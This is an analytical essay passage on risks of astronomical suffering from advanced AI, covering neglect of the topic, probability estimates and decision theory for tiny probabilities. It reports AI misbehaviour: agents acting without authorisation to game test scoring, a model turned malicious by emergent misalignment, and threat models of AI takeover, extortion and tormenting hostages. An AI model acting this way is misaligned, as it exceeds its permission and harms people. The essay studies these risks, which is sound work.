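Their criticism applies to people who are confident that the future will be wonderful if humanity survives. Such people can still expect AI to kill everyone, but extinction looks to them like the only disaster worth preventing. However, someone could also reach a very high ratio without wishful thinking, by arguing that future people will have great power and will use it to create what they value. That argument may be wrong, but calling it wishful doesn't identify the mistake.

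Motives can also distort judgement in the other direction. The people who know most about s-risks also have the most invested in the subject. A researcher who has worked on it for ten years would find it painful to conclude that the outcomes are negligible.

### The pull of one's own survival

Preventing extinction appeals to self-interest as well as altruism, because it would save the person doing the work and everyone she loves. Althaus and Gloor point out that most s-risks lie in the distant future and often involve small or unfamiliar minds that people find hard to empathise with. They do not think caring about one's own survival is misguided, but they say that someone who also cares a great deal about suffering may need to make a deliberate effort to give it enough attention.

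The way people enter the field offers some support. 80,000 Hours describes how Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, was sceptical that people should give priority to the distant future. He decided to work on AI safety once he saw that advanced AI was a danger to people alive today. 80,000 Hours makes the same appeal to its readers, calculating that lowering a risk of killing everyone by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, even if future generations count for nothing. There is no equally simple calculation for digital minds that don't exist yet. Nanda's story concerns other people's survival as well as his own, so it is better evidence of a preference for helping people alive now than of selfishness.

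Suffering can get very little attention even when nobody doubts that it is happening. Charitable efforts to end factory farming receive about $400 million a year worldwide, while philanthropists spend between $6 billion and $10 billion on climate change. Many people think animals matter less than humans, which may explain part of the difference. An s-risk that affected unfamiliar minds would probably get little attention too.

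People may care less about extinction than this explanation suggests. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all participants thought that no catastrophe was best and extinction worst. But when asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or between 80 per cent dead and everyone dead, fewer than a quarter chose the second. Most were thinking mainly of the people who would die, and saw nothing uniquely bad about the loss of all future generations.

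When participants read that survivors would go on to build a future better than today's world in every conceivable way, roughly three-quarters judged the step to extinction the greater one. Their view of extinction depended heavily on how good they thought the future would be, which suggests that the usual case for giving extinction special importance relies on an assumption about the future that people may not notice they are making. The experiment did not test s-risks, because it offered no future worse than an empty one. The experiments by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues described earlier did ask when a world would be worse than nothing, but they measured how people value such worlds, not whether people think about or expect them.

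### A shared label

Althaus and Gloor also blame vocabulary for the neglect. "Existential risk" covers some hellish futures as well as empty ones, but many writers use it to mean extinction alone. They cite the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which at the time described its subject as "human extinction-level risks", and a magazine article about Bostrom's work on existential risk with the headline "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction". Neither would have given readers much reason to ask whether some futures in which humanity survives might be worse than extinction.

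More recent documents use categories just as broad. Grey and Segerie reproduce a chart, based on Bostrom's, in which the most severe kind of harm is "crushing". This includes both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life, so the chart has no separate category for harms worse than death. They also call s-risks a special class of existential risks, although Althaus and Gloor's example showed that some s-risks are not existential. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a probability of over 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. That category covers both endless torment and a quick death, so we cannot tell from the answers how many researchers expect anything worse than extinction.

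A broad label can hide both attention to s-risks and concern about them. An organisation that tries to reduce "existential risk", for example, may already be working against permanent tyranny, which could be an s-risk. The label is harmful when people prevent the most familiar disaster it covers and assume they have dealt with the others.

Explaining s-risks to more people may not be enough to enlarge the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk has listed 65 summer research fellows since 2020, more people than 80,000 Hours thought were working on the subject in 2022. Only five of them now appear among its staff or research affiliates. All 65 had the chance to learn the arguments in detail, so ignorance cannot be why the others work elsewhere. They did not necessarily find the arguments weak, either. The Center can afford few permanent staff, and some former fellows may use what they learned in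 jobs at AI companies or universities. The fellowship itself also has few places. In 2025 it received a record number of applications and accepted four people, partly to keep the quality of mentoring high.

### Underrating "at least one of many"

Suffering on a vast scale could come about in several ways, and the chance that at least one of them happens is no lower than the chance of any particular one. Althaus and Gloor suspect that people miss this because of the disjunction fallacy, which is judging "A or B" to be less likely than A alone.

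In *How alike is it versus how likely is it* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1993), participants read short descriptions of people and ranked the categories each person might belong to. Some categories contained others. For instance, if a description fit the stereotype of a literature student, the options might include both literature and the humanities. Anyone who studies literature studies a humanities subject, so the humanities must be at least as likely. Many participants still ranked literature higher, because the description resembled a typical literature student more than a typical humanities student.

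The experiment did not test judgements about s-risks or the distant future. The comparison is still reasonable, because "astronomical suffering by some route or other" is a vague category that doesn't resemble anything in particular. Althaus and Gloor quote a further explanation from the psychologists Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes. People start from the low probability of a single component and adjust too little for the number of components. They may also underestimate each component because it is hard to imagine, which lowers their estimate for the whole group.

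The same error should affect extinction, which could also happen in many ways. Stereotypes can also make a detailed story seem too likely. A vivid account of an AI that simulates suffering minds may seem more believable than the bare claim that AI will somehow cause suffering, although each added detail can only lower the probability. S-risk researchers often explain their subject through such stories, so their readers may underestimate the general danger and overestimate the particular scenarios.

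### A sober judgement

The simplest explanation is that people have thought about these outcomes and concluded that they are very unlikely. 80,000 Hours takes this view and, unusually, states it publicly, along with considerations on the other side, such as the precedents of slavery and factory farming. It is unlikely to be avoiding the subject, since it wrote a profile of it and recommended further research.

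80,000 Hours acknowledges that its low estimate is a poorly informed guess, because so few people study s-risks. The neglect is partly self-perpetuating, since a low estimate discourages research, and without research nobody has much reason to revise the estimate. 80,000 Hours does not put s-risks among its top problems, but it partly counters this effect by arguing that research on how to reduce them might be particularly important.

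People may also stay away because they don't know what to do. The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in its annual review that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks could have unintended consequences. It researches when it is safe to intervene, including how its own projects might backfire. Someone who fully accepted the importance of s-risks could therefore decide to work on pandemics, where she can at least help improve masks or monitor waste water. Her judgement about her chance of helping would be enough to explain that choice, without any bias. Whether extinction deserves higher priority is a separate question, which depends on the comparison of stakes and probabilities already described.

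### Saying less on purpose

Some of the silence may be deliberate, partly out of concern for readers. If thinking about endless suffering can make professional researchers depressed, a graphic account could harm an anxious stranger who can do nothing about it. *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), a book by Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering, is partly about the personal difficulties of working to reduce suffering, so people in the field evidently take this burden seriously. This concern is a good reason to leave out lurid detail but a much weaker reason to avoid the subject, since people can discuss a fatal disease without describing every symptom.

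Another reason is the fear that public discussion could encourage threats. Althaus and Gloor say that a ruthless party to a conflict might threaten to cause suffering to put pressure on a compassionate one. Explaining publicly how to make such threats effective could make them more likely. Researchers can reduce that danger by publishing work on how to prevent conflict in general and keeping specific details private. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that much of its research on when to intervene "remains non-public", but it gives no reason, so this isn't evidence that it is concerned about threats. Still, anyone who measures the field by its publications will underestimate how much research exists.

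S-risk researchers also have to get on with people who want humanity to survive and spread through space. Many of those people work on AI safety and would be alarmed to hear colleagues say that an empty universe might be better. Althaus and Gloor advise cooperation, arguing that people who care about the long-term future will otherwise lose influence to those who do not care about it at all. A writer who takes this advice may emphasise safer AI and say little about whether survival is good, which makes it harder for readers to see how much the two groups disagree.

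Reluctance to discuss the subject cannot explain most of the neglect, because the main groups are also trying to attract attention. In late 2025 the Center for Reducing Suffering started a newsletter to make its work more accessible and said it was reaching out to new audiences. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to hire someone to build a community around its research, and both groups were asking the public for donations.

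### How to tell bias from judgement

All the biases described here may play a part, but no experiment cited for them measured what people think about s-risks. Researchers could measure this fairly directly by telling two groups that an AI will build vast numbers of working machines that may have feelings, and that the AI does not care what they feel. They would ask one group how likely the machines are to mostly suffer, and the other how likely they are to mostly enjoy themselves. If people thought enjoyment much more likely and could give no reason for it, wishful thinking would be a good explanation. If the two probabilities were similar, people would probably not be denying the possibility of suffering because it is unpleasant.

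It would also help to know what happens when sceptical experts study the subject properly. The people who now know most about s-risks chose to learn about them, so their high level of concern is weak evidence. A better test would be to pick AI safety researchers at random and pay them to spend a month on the arguments from both sides, while a comparison group studied an equally speculative but less disturbing danger. If the first group raised its probability estimates and the second did not, past inattention would look like a mistake. If estimates stayed low but the researchers said they now understood the subject better, that would support the sober explanation. If estimates rose but hardly anyone wanted to continue, that would suggest aversion or a lack of useful things to do.

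Another way to check estimates of s-risks is to look at the forecasters' records. Nobody can score a prediction about the next million years, but the same people can predict unpleasant events over the next year, such as wars, epidemics and serious AI accidents. Forecasters who regularly give such events too low a probability should trust their own low estimates of s-risks less, and the same applies to high estimates from forecasters who regularly go too high.

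The response to emergent misalignment suggests, though only weakly, that better evidence would do more for the field than telling people that they are in denial. Malicious AI characters are an unpleasant subject, and before the first paper appeared few people were studying how a narrow flaw in training might produce them. Once there was a clear result that others could reproduce, aversion did not keep OpenAI, Anthropic and many others from investigating it. They were interested in misalignment generally, however, and most of them may never have thought about s-risks.

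## How likely such outcomes are

People who study worse-than-death scenarios seldom give numerical probabilities for them. They tend to describe the scenarios as "plausible", "very unlikely" or "not negligible", often with different outcomes in mind.

### What people have estimated

In 2017, Sotala and Gloor claimed that s-risks are comparable to extinction risk in both probability and severity. In 2022, 80,000 Hours guessed that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. The two claims cover different outcomes. Sotala and Gloor include what they call an "astronomical suffering outcome", in which only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction suffers many times more in total than everyone in Earth's history. 80,000 Hours accepts that a large future might contain that much suffering, but its low guess covers only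 futures so bad that an empty one would be better.

| Source | Date | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | Severe suffering far beyond all that has existed on Earth | About as probable as extinction |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth | Possible, especially if the future population is very large |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Worse than extinction | Very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction |
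| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction |

A person can expect the future to contain far more misery than the past and still think that future better than an empty one. Roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far. If the future contains 10^16 people and one in a thousand has a miserable life, there will be 10^13 miserable lives, a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived. But if the other 999 in every thousand are happy, only someone who thinks it takes more than 999 happy lives to outweigh one miserable life would prefer an empty future.

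Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a future that large. If it happens, she thinks there is a one in three chance that at least one life in a thousand is miserable, and a one in a thousand chance that miserable lives outnumber happy ones. Her probability for vast suffering is then 0.3 × 1/3, or 10 per cent, and her probability for a future with more miserable lives than happy ones is 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.03 per cent. She could truthfully give either figure as the probability of an s-risk, although the first is more than 300 times the second.

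The same fact about the future can make suffering on an astronomical scale more likely but a future with more suffering than happiness less likely. Sotala and Gloor describe an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who imagined civilisations using some of their resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take equal resources to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would leave more happiness than suffering overall. But a civilisation able to do this could also produce astronomical suffering, perhaps to extort something from people who care about preventing it.

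Numbers for the worst scenarios are hard to find. On an online forum, someone who works on AI alignment suggested that the chance of an AI tormenting a great many people forever might be one in a million, or one in a billion. He supposed that the worst pain is up to a hundred times as intense as the best pleasure, and that a very good future has a 50 per cent chance. Even at one in a million, the expected suffering is then 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001, and the expected pleasure of 0.5 is 5,000 times as large. When another participant suggested that language models might learn vengefulness by imitating people, he agreed that this made the risk higher than one in a million. His estimate can't have rested on much evidence if one reasonable suggestion was enough to change it.

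The other participant's own estimate was even weaker. He gave a 50 per cent chance that language models suffer and a 50 per cent chance that they would want revenge, and multiplied them to get a 25 per cent risk. Being unsure about a claim doesn't justify giving it a probability of one half, and the calculation also leaves out most of what would have to happen. The AI would have to escape human control, choose to torment people rather than kill or ignore them, and keep doing so indefinitely. If each of those steps had a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it, the risk would fall from 25 per cent to 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000.

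Surveys about AI catastrophe are little help in estimating how likely worse-than-death outcomes are, because their categories are too broad. At one AI safety summit, the median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Disempowered humans might live comfortably under an AI's protection or miserably under its control, and the survey's category covers both.

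Michael Aird's database of existential-risk estimates, last updated in May 2023, includes two warnings that also apply to s-risks. It is often unclear what someone is estimating, and many of the estimators had seen each other's figures, so ten similar numbers may reflect far fewer than ten independent judgements. The second problem is probably worse in a field as small as s-risk research. Without reliable numbers, the best anyone can do is examine how such an outcome would come about.

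### Why an indifferent AI would have no use for torment

The main reason to expect death rather than torment from a misaligned AI is that torment serves almost no goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a recent version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. It has four steps:

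1. An AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, and very few of them have anything to do with whether people are happy or suffering.
2. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
3. People and the rest of life on Earth are made of useful matter and energy, so a powerful AI that doesn't care about them has a reason to use them up.
4. Keeping people alive to suffer would take resources away from the goal and bring nothing in return.

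The forum essay *But why would the AI kill us?* supports the third step with Yudkowsky's line that an AI need not hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". In the 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares also described human deaths as a side effect of such an AI pursuing its goals.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a future controlled by such an AI to be "empty and lifeless". They include a parable in which an AI burns everyone for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppets that move and speak in complicated ways. Neither the puppets nor the AI can feel anything. They regard this future as a terrible waste, but it scores zero on the crude calculus used earlier because it contains no happy or unhappy lives.

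The argument depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, so keeping eight billion people alive would take at least 800 billion watts. That is a lot by present standards, but only about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. An AI that could use the energy of a whole star would give up almost nothing by keeping everyone alive, so even a very weak reason would be enough. Whether survival was good for people would depend on the reason.

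Some people who expect a takeover doubt that everyone would die. One forum writer published rough probabilities for the outcomes of a misaligned AI takeover, and later lowered his figure for mass death to perhaps 40 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also in the supplement, they compare building such an AI to drinking poison and hoping for a miracle cure. The cure might leave the patient paralysed from the neck down, they add, so even survival might not be especially good.

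The first step also treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. But companies train their systems on human writing and then reward behaviour that people like. This training could make an AI care about people, perhaps imperfectly, or it could teach the AI human cruelty. Either way, the AI's goals are much more likely to involve people than randomly drawn goals would be.

Most researchers who worry about s-risks accept that few goals include suffering for its own sake, but they argue that it could come about in other ways, some of which require no interest in suffering.

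### Suffering as a by-product of useful work

Some of the work an AI does to pursue its goal might require programs complicated enough to suffer. If the goal were indifferent to suffering, and preventing it took extra effort, the AI would have no reason to prevent it.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI that builds workers might give them something like pain. Pain guides behaviour, and the fact that it evolved suggests that it may be the simplest way of doing so. People feel at least some empathy for one another, but the evolutionary pressures that produced it may not apply to an AI with no rivals and no need for allies.

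The workers might not get much happiness either. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative and positive emotions serve different functions. Fear makes an animal want to escape, and disgust makes it want to get rid of something. Joy encourages play and exploration, which gradually build skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for a task might need them to react quickly to problems but have no use for their friendships or independent skills, so it could create minds with many negative emotions and few positive ones.

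But a warning signal doesn't have to hurt. A thermostat responds to cold without suffering, and engineers already train programs by giving them numerical scores. Evolution had to build on existing nervous systems, while an AI could design its workers from scratch and might find that feelings use resources without being needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that do the work without suffering.

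The likelihood also depends heavily on what it takes to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI will probably create huge numbers of suffering minds by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as some philosophers think, such minds should be much rarer. Asking today's language models doesn't settle the question, because they report pain or enjoyment depending on how people prompt them. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that digital minds can suffer will consider this route 50 times as likely as someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent, even if they agree about everything else.

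Simulations could cause the same problem. A civilisation could simulate the evolution of life on many planets to find out what kinds of aliens it might meet. If the simulated animals were detailed enough to feel anything, they would suffer from hunger and disease as real animals do. But forecasters usually leave out details that don't affect the answer. Meteorologists don't model every molecule of air, and a civilisation might similarly predict what aliens would do without recreating every animal in their past.

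Even an AI that aimed to benefit everyone might accept some of this suffering. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives, or about 10^19 a day. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI maximising total happiness might take such a figure literally. It might use suffering workers that were ready now rather than take another day to design happy ones, although it would prefer a universe with no suffering, all else being equal.

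The most serious gap in the indifference argument is that an AI indifferent to humans could still create other minds that suffer. In the parable of the puppets, the AI's machines sometimes carry out mind-like computations but never experience anything. If they did experience something, and it was mostly pain, the story would end in an s-risk instead of an empty universe. 80,000 Hours notes that an AI might go on developing technology after killing everyone, and that the future could then still contain digital minds or animals that matter. Human extinction therefore doesn't rule out an s-risk. The indifference argument gives people good reason to expect that such an AI would not torment them personally, but much less reason to expect that nobody would suffer.

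### How a near miss would work

If a programming error reversed an AI's goal, the harm would be greater the more completely its designers had captured human values. An AI whose only goal was to keep a certain bridge standing would instead try to destroy it, which would leave nobody in torment. But suppose an AI scores worlds by how good they are for people, giving a flourishing world +100, an empty one 0 and a world of torment −100. With the sign reversed, torment scores +100 and becomes the AI's best possible outcome. The AI would already have detailed information about what makes people miserable, because it needed that information to avoid making them so.

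Errors other than a reversed sign could also lead to such outcomes. Sotala and Gloor point out that people have often defended suffering by appealing to values that now seem pointless. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from all of human history might give too much weight to such ideas. It might also learn the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and apply it far more thoroughly than any court could.

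For a near miss to cause an s-risk, the designers would have to get almost everything right and then make one of the few mistakes that lead an AI meant to care about people to harm them instead. Most errors would make the AI's values less precise or replace them with something irrelevant. The designers would also have to overlook the mistake until the AI was too powerful to correct, although an AI that was clearly trying to hurt people would be hard to miss in testing. A near miss therefore seems less likely than suffering as a by-product, which requires only indifference to suffering.

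Yudkowsky suggested in 2017, as Sotala and Gloor describe, that designers could avoid giving an AI a complete picture of human values, so that reversing its goal would not point it towards anything people consider worse than death. Language models make this harder because they learn from human writing and can already describe what people dread, though describing something is very different from having it as a goal. Rather than an AI that acts on its own complete theory of what is good, many developers want one that follows instructions. Such an AI has fewer values to reverse, but the outcome depends on whoever gives the instructions.

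### Cruel people in control

An AI that obeys its owner could cause terrible suffering if its owner wanted it to. This would require no technical failure, conscious software or new kind of motive. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research showing that sadism tends to go together with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually interested in power and good at getting it. If one person in a hundred had these traits, and such people were three times as likely as others to end up in charge of a powerful AI, about 3 per cent of those in charge would have them.

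The desire for retribution may be a bigger danger than sadism, because it is much more common. Many people who would never hurt anyone for pleasure think that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when it protects nobody. A ruler could use that belief to justify punishing enemies endlessly, and advanced medicine could keep the victims alive.

Dictators have needed soldiers, officials and jailers, any of whom might refuse an order or join a rebellion. A ruler with obedient AI systems could manage without them. One forum writer considers a near miss increasingly likely, in which powerful people align AI with themselves and rule everyone else for ever. He thinks mass servitude is a typical result of such a near miss. But a life of servitude is not always worse than death. Rulers also often use terror to stay in power, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would need it less. Such a ruler might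 still be cruel out of hatred or for cruelty's own sake, but those motives are rarer.

How likely these outcomes are also depends on how they are defined. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligent AI tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If even one in a million of the eight billion owners were a sadist, sadists would run 8,000 worlds, and suffering on an astronomical scale would be almost certain. But if nearly all the other owners used their worlds well, most people would still consider that future far better than an empty one.

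### Conflict between AI systems

Two AI systems might cause suffering in a conflict even if neither wanted it. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the usual explanations of why rational people go to war would apply to AI systems too. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100 units, and each would use up 20 units by fighting. If they are equally strong and both know it, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 units from a fight. Any split that gives each more than 30 would leave both better off than fighting, so both have a reason to make a deal.

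But if each AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 80 − 20 = 60 units from fighting and will refuse anything less. Together they want at least 120 units, and only 100 are available. At least one must be overestimating its chances, but neither can rely on what the other says about its strength, because both would gain by exaggerating. They may also fail to agree because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes.

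A fight between AIs may not hurt anyone, but it becomes an s-risk if one side creates or captures minds that can suffer and uses them as hostages. Taking hostages would work only against an opponent that cared about suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against giving an AI a fallback goal of reducing suffering in case its main goal fails, since rival AIs could then pressure it by threatening to cause more suffering.

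The alignment specialist who suggested odds of one in a million thought an AI would torment people forever only to carry out a threat. He considered this very unlikely, because the threat would have to fail, and the AI would then have to win anyway and follow through with nothing left to gain. That is a good reason to think it rare, but an AI might deliberately make itself unable to back down, because people take a threat more seriously when whoever makes it has no choice about carrying it out. On the other hand, two AIs might be able to inspect each other's programs, which would make it easier for them than for governments to prove their strength and commit to a deal. Nobody knows which consideration matters more.

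### Adding up the routes

In *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, Daniel admits that any particular scenario he can describe is unlikely to happen exactly as described. He is concerned because the range of such scenarios is broad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's argument from many independent causes, discussed earlier, relies on the same point.

How much this raises the total depends on how closely the routes are connected. Suppose there are ten, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 per cent. If either all ten happen or none do, the total is still 0.1 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the routes share some conditions but not others. In the table below, each route still has a probability of 0.1 per cent, but all ten require the same condition to be met.

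| Probability of the shared condition | Probability of each route if the condition holds | Probability that at least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 0.1% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.96% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.65% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.10% |

When several routes depend on the same condition, their combined probability cannot be higher than the probability of that condition, however many routes there are. This limit hardly matters if the condition is fairly likely, but it matters if the condition is very unlikely. Suffering workers and suffering simulations both require digital minds that can suffer, so evidence that such minds are impossible would rule out both, but not a cruel ruler with human victims. Most of the AI routes require someone or something to gain lasting control, and a good way of preventing this would make nearly all of them less likely.

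People can also easily count the same route more than once. Someone who gives conflict between AIs a probability of 0.1 per cent might split it into conflict over energy, territory and old grievances, then give each of those 0.1 per cent. This would triple her estimate, though she had learned nothing new. She should instead divide the original 0.1 per cent among the three.

Adding more routes does little to raise the total probability if each route is extremely unlikely. Ten routes with one chance in a million each have a combined probability of at most one in 100,000, whether or not they are independent, and it would take about 10,000 independent ones to reach 1 per cent. Someone who thinks every route is absurd would need evidence about particular routes to change their mind.

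### What AI systems have done so far

The 2019 bug that reversed the goal of an OpenAI language model also reversed a penalty meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary English. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) explains that reversing the goal alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

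The bug shows that one mistake can reverse a system's goal while leaving its abilities intact, as a near miss requires. It also shows why most such mistakes would be less dangerous, since reversing the reward alone would probably have ruined the model. The researchers noticed the problem as soon as they looked, and the model had no reason to hide it and could not resist correction.

Emergent misalignment is more relevant to systems like those in use now. In the first paper on it, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to them. The effect disappeared when the training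 examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer-security class. The model had apparently learned something about the sort of character who would secretly sabotage a user's work, as well as how to write bad code.

This weakens the idea that a training error will leave an AI with a random goal, because the model ended up imitating a recognisable human type, the villain. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the earlier example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which imitated human vengefulness in 2023. Malice may therefore be a more common failure in systems trained on human writing than it would be among random goals.

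But a model that writes like a villain for a few sentences doesn't necessarily have a villain's lasting aims, and Betley and colleagues chose questions that were likely to bring out the behaviour. The behaviour also seems fairly easy to reverse, since OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a misaligned model. Villains in human writing tend to want power or money. Very few want to torment everyone for ever, so even an AI that became a villain might be more likely to cause a tyranny than the worst kind of s-risk.

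In 2026, AI agents acted without authorisation in several incidents. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated one and found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how their test was scored. Their behaviour fits the indifference argument better than it fits malice. They ignored other people's boundaries because doing so might help with a task, and they showed no sign of wanting anyone to suffer. An AI with the same attitude and far more power might also ignore the suffering of the programs it used, if programs could suffer. The incident is some evidence for this kind of indifference, but not for whether digital minds can suffer or how many a future AI would create.

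## How to decide when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous

Nobody has a reliable probability for the worst futures, so what people should do about them depends heavily on how they treat small probabilities in general. Suppose a foundation can either spend its money on a program that is certain to spare a million people a life of torment, or on removing a risk that 10^30 people will suffer the same fate. Its choice might differ depending on whether that risk is 1 in 100, 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10^20.

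Removing the risk has the higher expected value at all three probabilities, which give 10^28, 10^23 and 10^10 expected victims. Even the smallest figure is 10,000 times the million people who could be saved instead. Most people would agree to remove the risk first if its probability were 1 in 100, but at 1 in 10^20, abandoning a million people to do so looks much like handing money to Pascal's mugger. The natural response is to look for a rule that follows expected value for ordinary risks and stops somewhere before 1 in 10^20. Philosophers have found it very hard to state such a rule without accepting something else that seems absurd.

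### A thousand small steps

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains the difficulty with a story about a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. The man accepts, and the devil keeps offering ten times as many years for another slight cut in the probability. After 50,000 exchanges, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night. Each exchange looked like an excellent deal, but by accepting them all he lost the year he started with.

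The same paradox arises with suffering. Most people would think a 99 per cent chance of ten years' torment is worse than the certainty of one year. A 98 per cent chance of a hundred years seems worse still. In the table below, each step makes the torment ten times longer and multiplies its probability by 0.99.

| Step | Years of torment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
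| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37% |
| 500 | 10^500 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.004% |

If every step is worse than the one before, step 1,000 must be worse than the certain year, even though the chance of any torment is only about 1 in 23,000. That chance falls below 1 in 10 million at step 1,604 and below 1 in 10^20 at step 4,583.

One response is to accept the conclusion. This position is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who holds it would choose a century of certain torment over a tiny chance of torment that lasted long enough.

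Another response is to deny that every step makes things worse, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Someone who stops at step 500 must hold that a 0.66 per cent chance of 10^500 years of torment is at least as bad as a 0.65 per cent chance of any longer torment, even though the probabilities differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The remaining response is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Someone could then hold that each step is worse than the one before and that step 1,000 is still better than the certain year. But whichever option she chose from the whole list, another would be better. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

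Physical limits don't remove the problem, though a sceptic might object that nothing in our universe could last 10^1,000 years. If no harm could be more than 10^30 times as bad as the certain year, the list would shrink to 30 steps, and the probability at the last one would still be 74 per cent. But many people would also think it worse to have half the chance of ten times as much torment, and 30 steps of that kind bring the probability down to about one in a billion.

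### Arguments for fanaticism

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how bad things can get is committed to fanaticism. Other arguments for fanaticism do not assume that we should maximise expected value. One, from Beckstead and Thomas, concerns events in a distant galaxy that nobody here can influence.

A timid official thinks that a 50 per cent chance of a million victims is at least as bad as a 49 per cent chance of any larger number. She has to choose between two policies for Earth, and she knows that a million people in a distant galaxy may suffer whichever she chooses. The columns show three possible states of the world and their probabilities.

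| Victims | 49% | 1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, under policy A | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| On Earth, under policy B | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| In the distant galaxy, under either policy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |

On Earth, policy A has a 1 per cent chance of a million victims, and policy B a 49 per cent chance of a trillion. B is obviously worse. But when the official adds the people in the distant galaxy, A has a 50 per cent chance of a million victims and B a 49 per cent chance of slightly more than a trillion. By her own standard, A is now at least as bad as B. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, uses a similar case in which the verdict depends on whether a stranger in another galaxy decided to attempt a rescue, which is irrelevant to what the official should do on Earth.

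The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has a related argument, which Russell examines in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). It relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that even most critics of expected value accept. Under this principle, one option is worse than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of harm, and more likely to reach some level.

Wilkinson imagines someone who rejects fanaticism and prefers a safe option to a risky one. She is also very unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. He shows that when she adds this uncertainty to both options, the risky one can become better by stochastic dominance. But if archaeologists found out how well those people lived, she would return to her original view that the risky option is no better, whatever the answer was. She knows what she would conclude after years of research but cannot rationally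 conclude it now. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism or with stochastic dominance. The argument about the galaxy relies on the principle that events we cannot affect don't change which of our options is better. To test it, Russell uses a gamble in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and 2^n happy lives are created if that takes n flips. A slightly worse gamble has the same odds but always creates one life fewer. Playing the better gamble here and in a distant galaxy should therefore beat playing the worse one in both places.

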